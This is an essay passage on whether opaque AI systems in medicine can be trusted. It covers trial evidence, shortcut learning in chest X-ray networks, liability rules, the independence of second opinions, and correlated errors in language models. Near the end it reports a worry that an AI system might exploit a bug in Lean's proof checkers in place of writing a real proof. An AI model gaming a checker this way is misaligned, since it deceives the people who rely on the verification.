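False alarms were no more frequent with AI, and in interim results radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings was 12% lower, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Some of those may have been slow-growing tumours that would never have made the women ill, so the benefit to patients could be smaller than a reader would expect from the percentages.

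The trial gives similar clinics a good reason to adopt the arrangement, even without an explanation of how the system calculates a risk score. The trial does not support using the system without radiologists, because it did not test that.

### Right for the wrong reason

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that evidence that an opaque AI system works can be enough to trust it, as it can be for medical treatments that nobody can explain. His examples include aspirin, which doctors prescribed for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and lithium, which stabilises mood for reasons that are still uncertain.

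Good explanations have also misled doctors. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors gave them drugs that suppress these heartbeats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported a randomised trial of two of these drugs. Of the 755 patients who took a drug, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

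Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a similar position in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A doctor can then be justified in believing a program's diagnosis without knowing how the program reached it, as long as she has evidence that the program is reliable. This evidence might include tests of the software, checks that it copes with small changes, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge of the field. Durán and Jongsma add that a reliable diagnosis does not settle how the doctor should act on it, which is partly an ethical question.

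Critics reply that a system can be right for a reason that will not last. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project in which researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate. A simpler program, trained on the same records, produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that made the prediction true. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern and decided that the network was too dangerous to use.

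More records would not have helped if other hospitals also treated asthmatic patients urgently. A randomised trial of the program in use would have exposed the problem, as London's supporters could point out, but patients might have died in it. The researchers found the problem by reading a rule, which put no one at risk.

Other shortcuts come from the equipment or the hospital. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the NIH. On new X-rays from the same two institutions, the network ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it 93.1% of the time, where guessing would give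 50%. On X-rays from Indiana University, it did so only 81.5% of the time.

A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture would have scored 0.861 on the first test. The network could easily have used this shortcut, since networks can identify which of the two institutions a picture came from more than 99.9% of the time. To test whether the unequal rates were responsible, the team built some training sets with equal rates and others with a tenfold difference. The tenfold difference improved scores at the two familiar institutions but not in Indiana. A developer who tested only on familiar hospitals would therefore have preferred the networks that had learned the shortcut.

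Tests under changed conditions can reveal a problem like this, and developers can then reduce it by balancing the training data. Sometimes they can find the problem just by sorting the cases they already have. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a network that detects collapsed lungs. On the same scale, it scored 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, but 0.77 for patients without one, whose collapsed lungs had not yet been treated.

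Passing a test at a new hospital is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network's shortcuts may work there too (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021, *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*). As with the photographs of moles next to rulers, another test adds little unless a system that relies on shortcuts would probably give different answers from one that detects the disease. Testers also cannot try a system on scanners or treatments that do not exist yet. A hospital can keep measuring errors after it installs a system, but it will discover a failure only after some patients have had wrong results.

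London's argument is therefore strongest when a hospital uses a system much as the trial did and keeps checking its results. Knowing something about how the system reaches those results helps most in deciding what to test, because someone who reads "asthma lowers the risk" knows to check the predictions for patients with asthma.

### Who answers for a mistake

Patients rarely test or monitor a doctor's work themselves. They trust a doctor they have never met partly because a licensing board examined her, a court can order her to pay damages for negligence, and another doctor can give a second opinion.

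Licensing is hard to transfer to AI. A medical examination covers a small sample of what doctors need to know. The licensing board assumes that a person who answers those questions well can also do many ordinary things it did not test, such as noticing that the name on the file belongs to another patient. A program could get the same marks without being able to do any of them. Regulators of medical devices avoid this assumption by authorising a program for a stated use, but the developer may want to change the program a month later. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can describe its planned changes and tests in advance, and then make those changes without applying again.

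Liability is easier to transfer, because it can fall on the company that makes a program or on the people who use it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A court must presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. An injured patient could therefore win compensation without learning how the program reached its result. The threat of such claims gives companies a reason to test their products, but patients cannot use it to judge whether a particular diagnosis is right.

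Academic conferences also hold people responsible. For its 2027 edition, STOC requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the paper. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, now accepts AI-written text, but Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that AI systems cannot be authors and that the human authors remain fully responsible. Gallardo and Cowen took this kind of responsibility seriously when, after withdrawing their proof, they promised not to announce another until specialists had reviewed it. Authors who do not understand their paper are unlikely to prevent errors in it, even if they accept the blame for them.

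A second opinion is useful if it is independent of the first. In the FBI study, a second examiner who compared the same prints without knowing the first one's conclusion would have caught every false match. But in a real case in 2004, an FBI examiner wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, and other FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match. The FBI's verifiers had known the first examiner's conclusion, according to the US Department of Justice inspector general's report, *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

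Language models' errors can fail to be independent even when the models never see each other's answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Confirmation of a diagnosis by a second company's chatbot may therefore be less reassuring than confirmation by a second doctor who has not heard the first one's view.

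Software developers can do better by designing for independence, as they have with Lean's proof checkers. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in these programs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen any system do this without being asked to. Lean's developers recommend running several checkers by different programmers, hoping that they will not share a bug. The three that Go Check Yourself used on the invariant subspace proof are each written in a different language.
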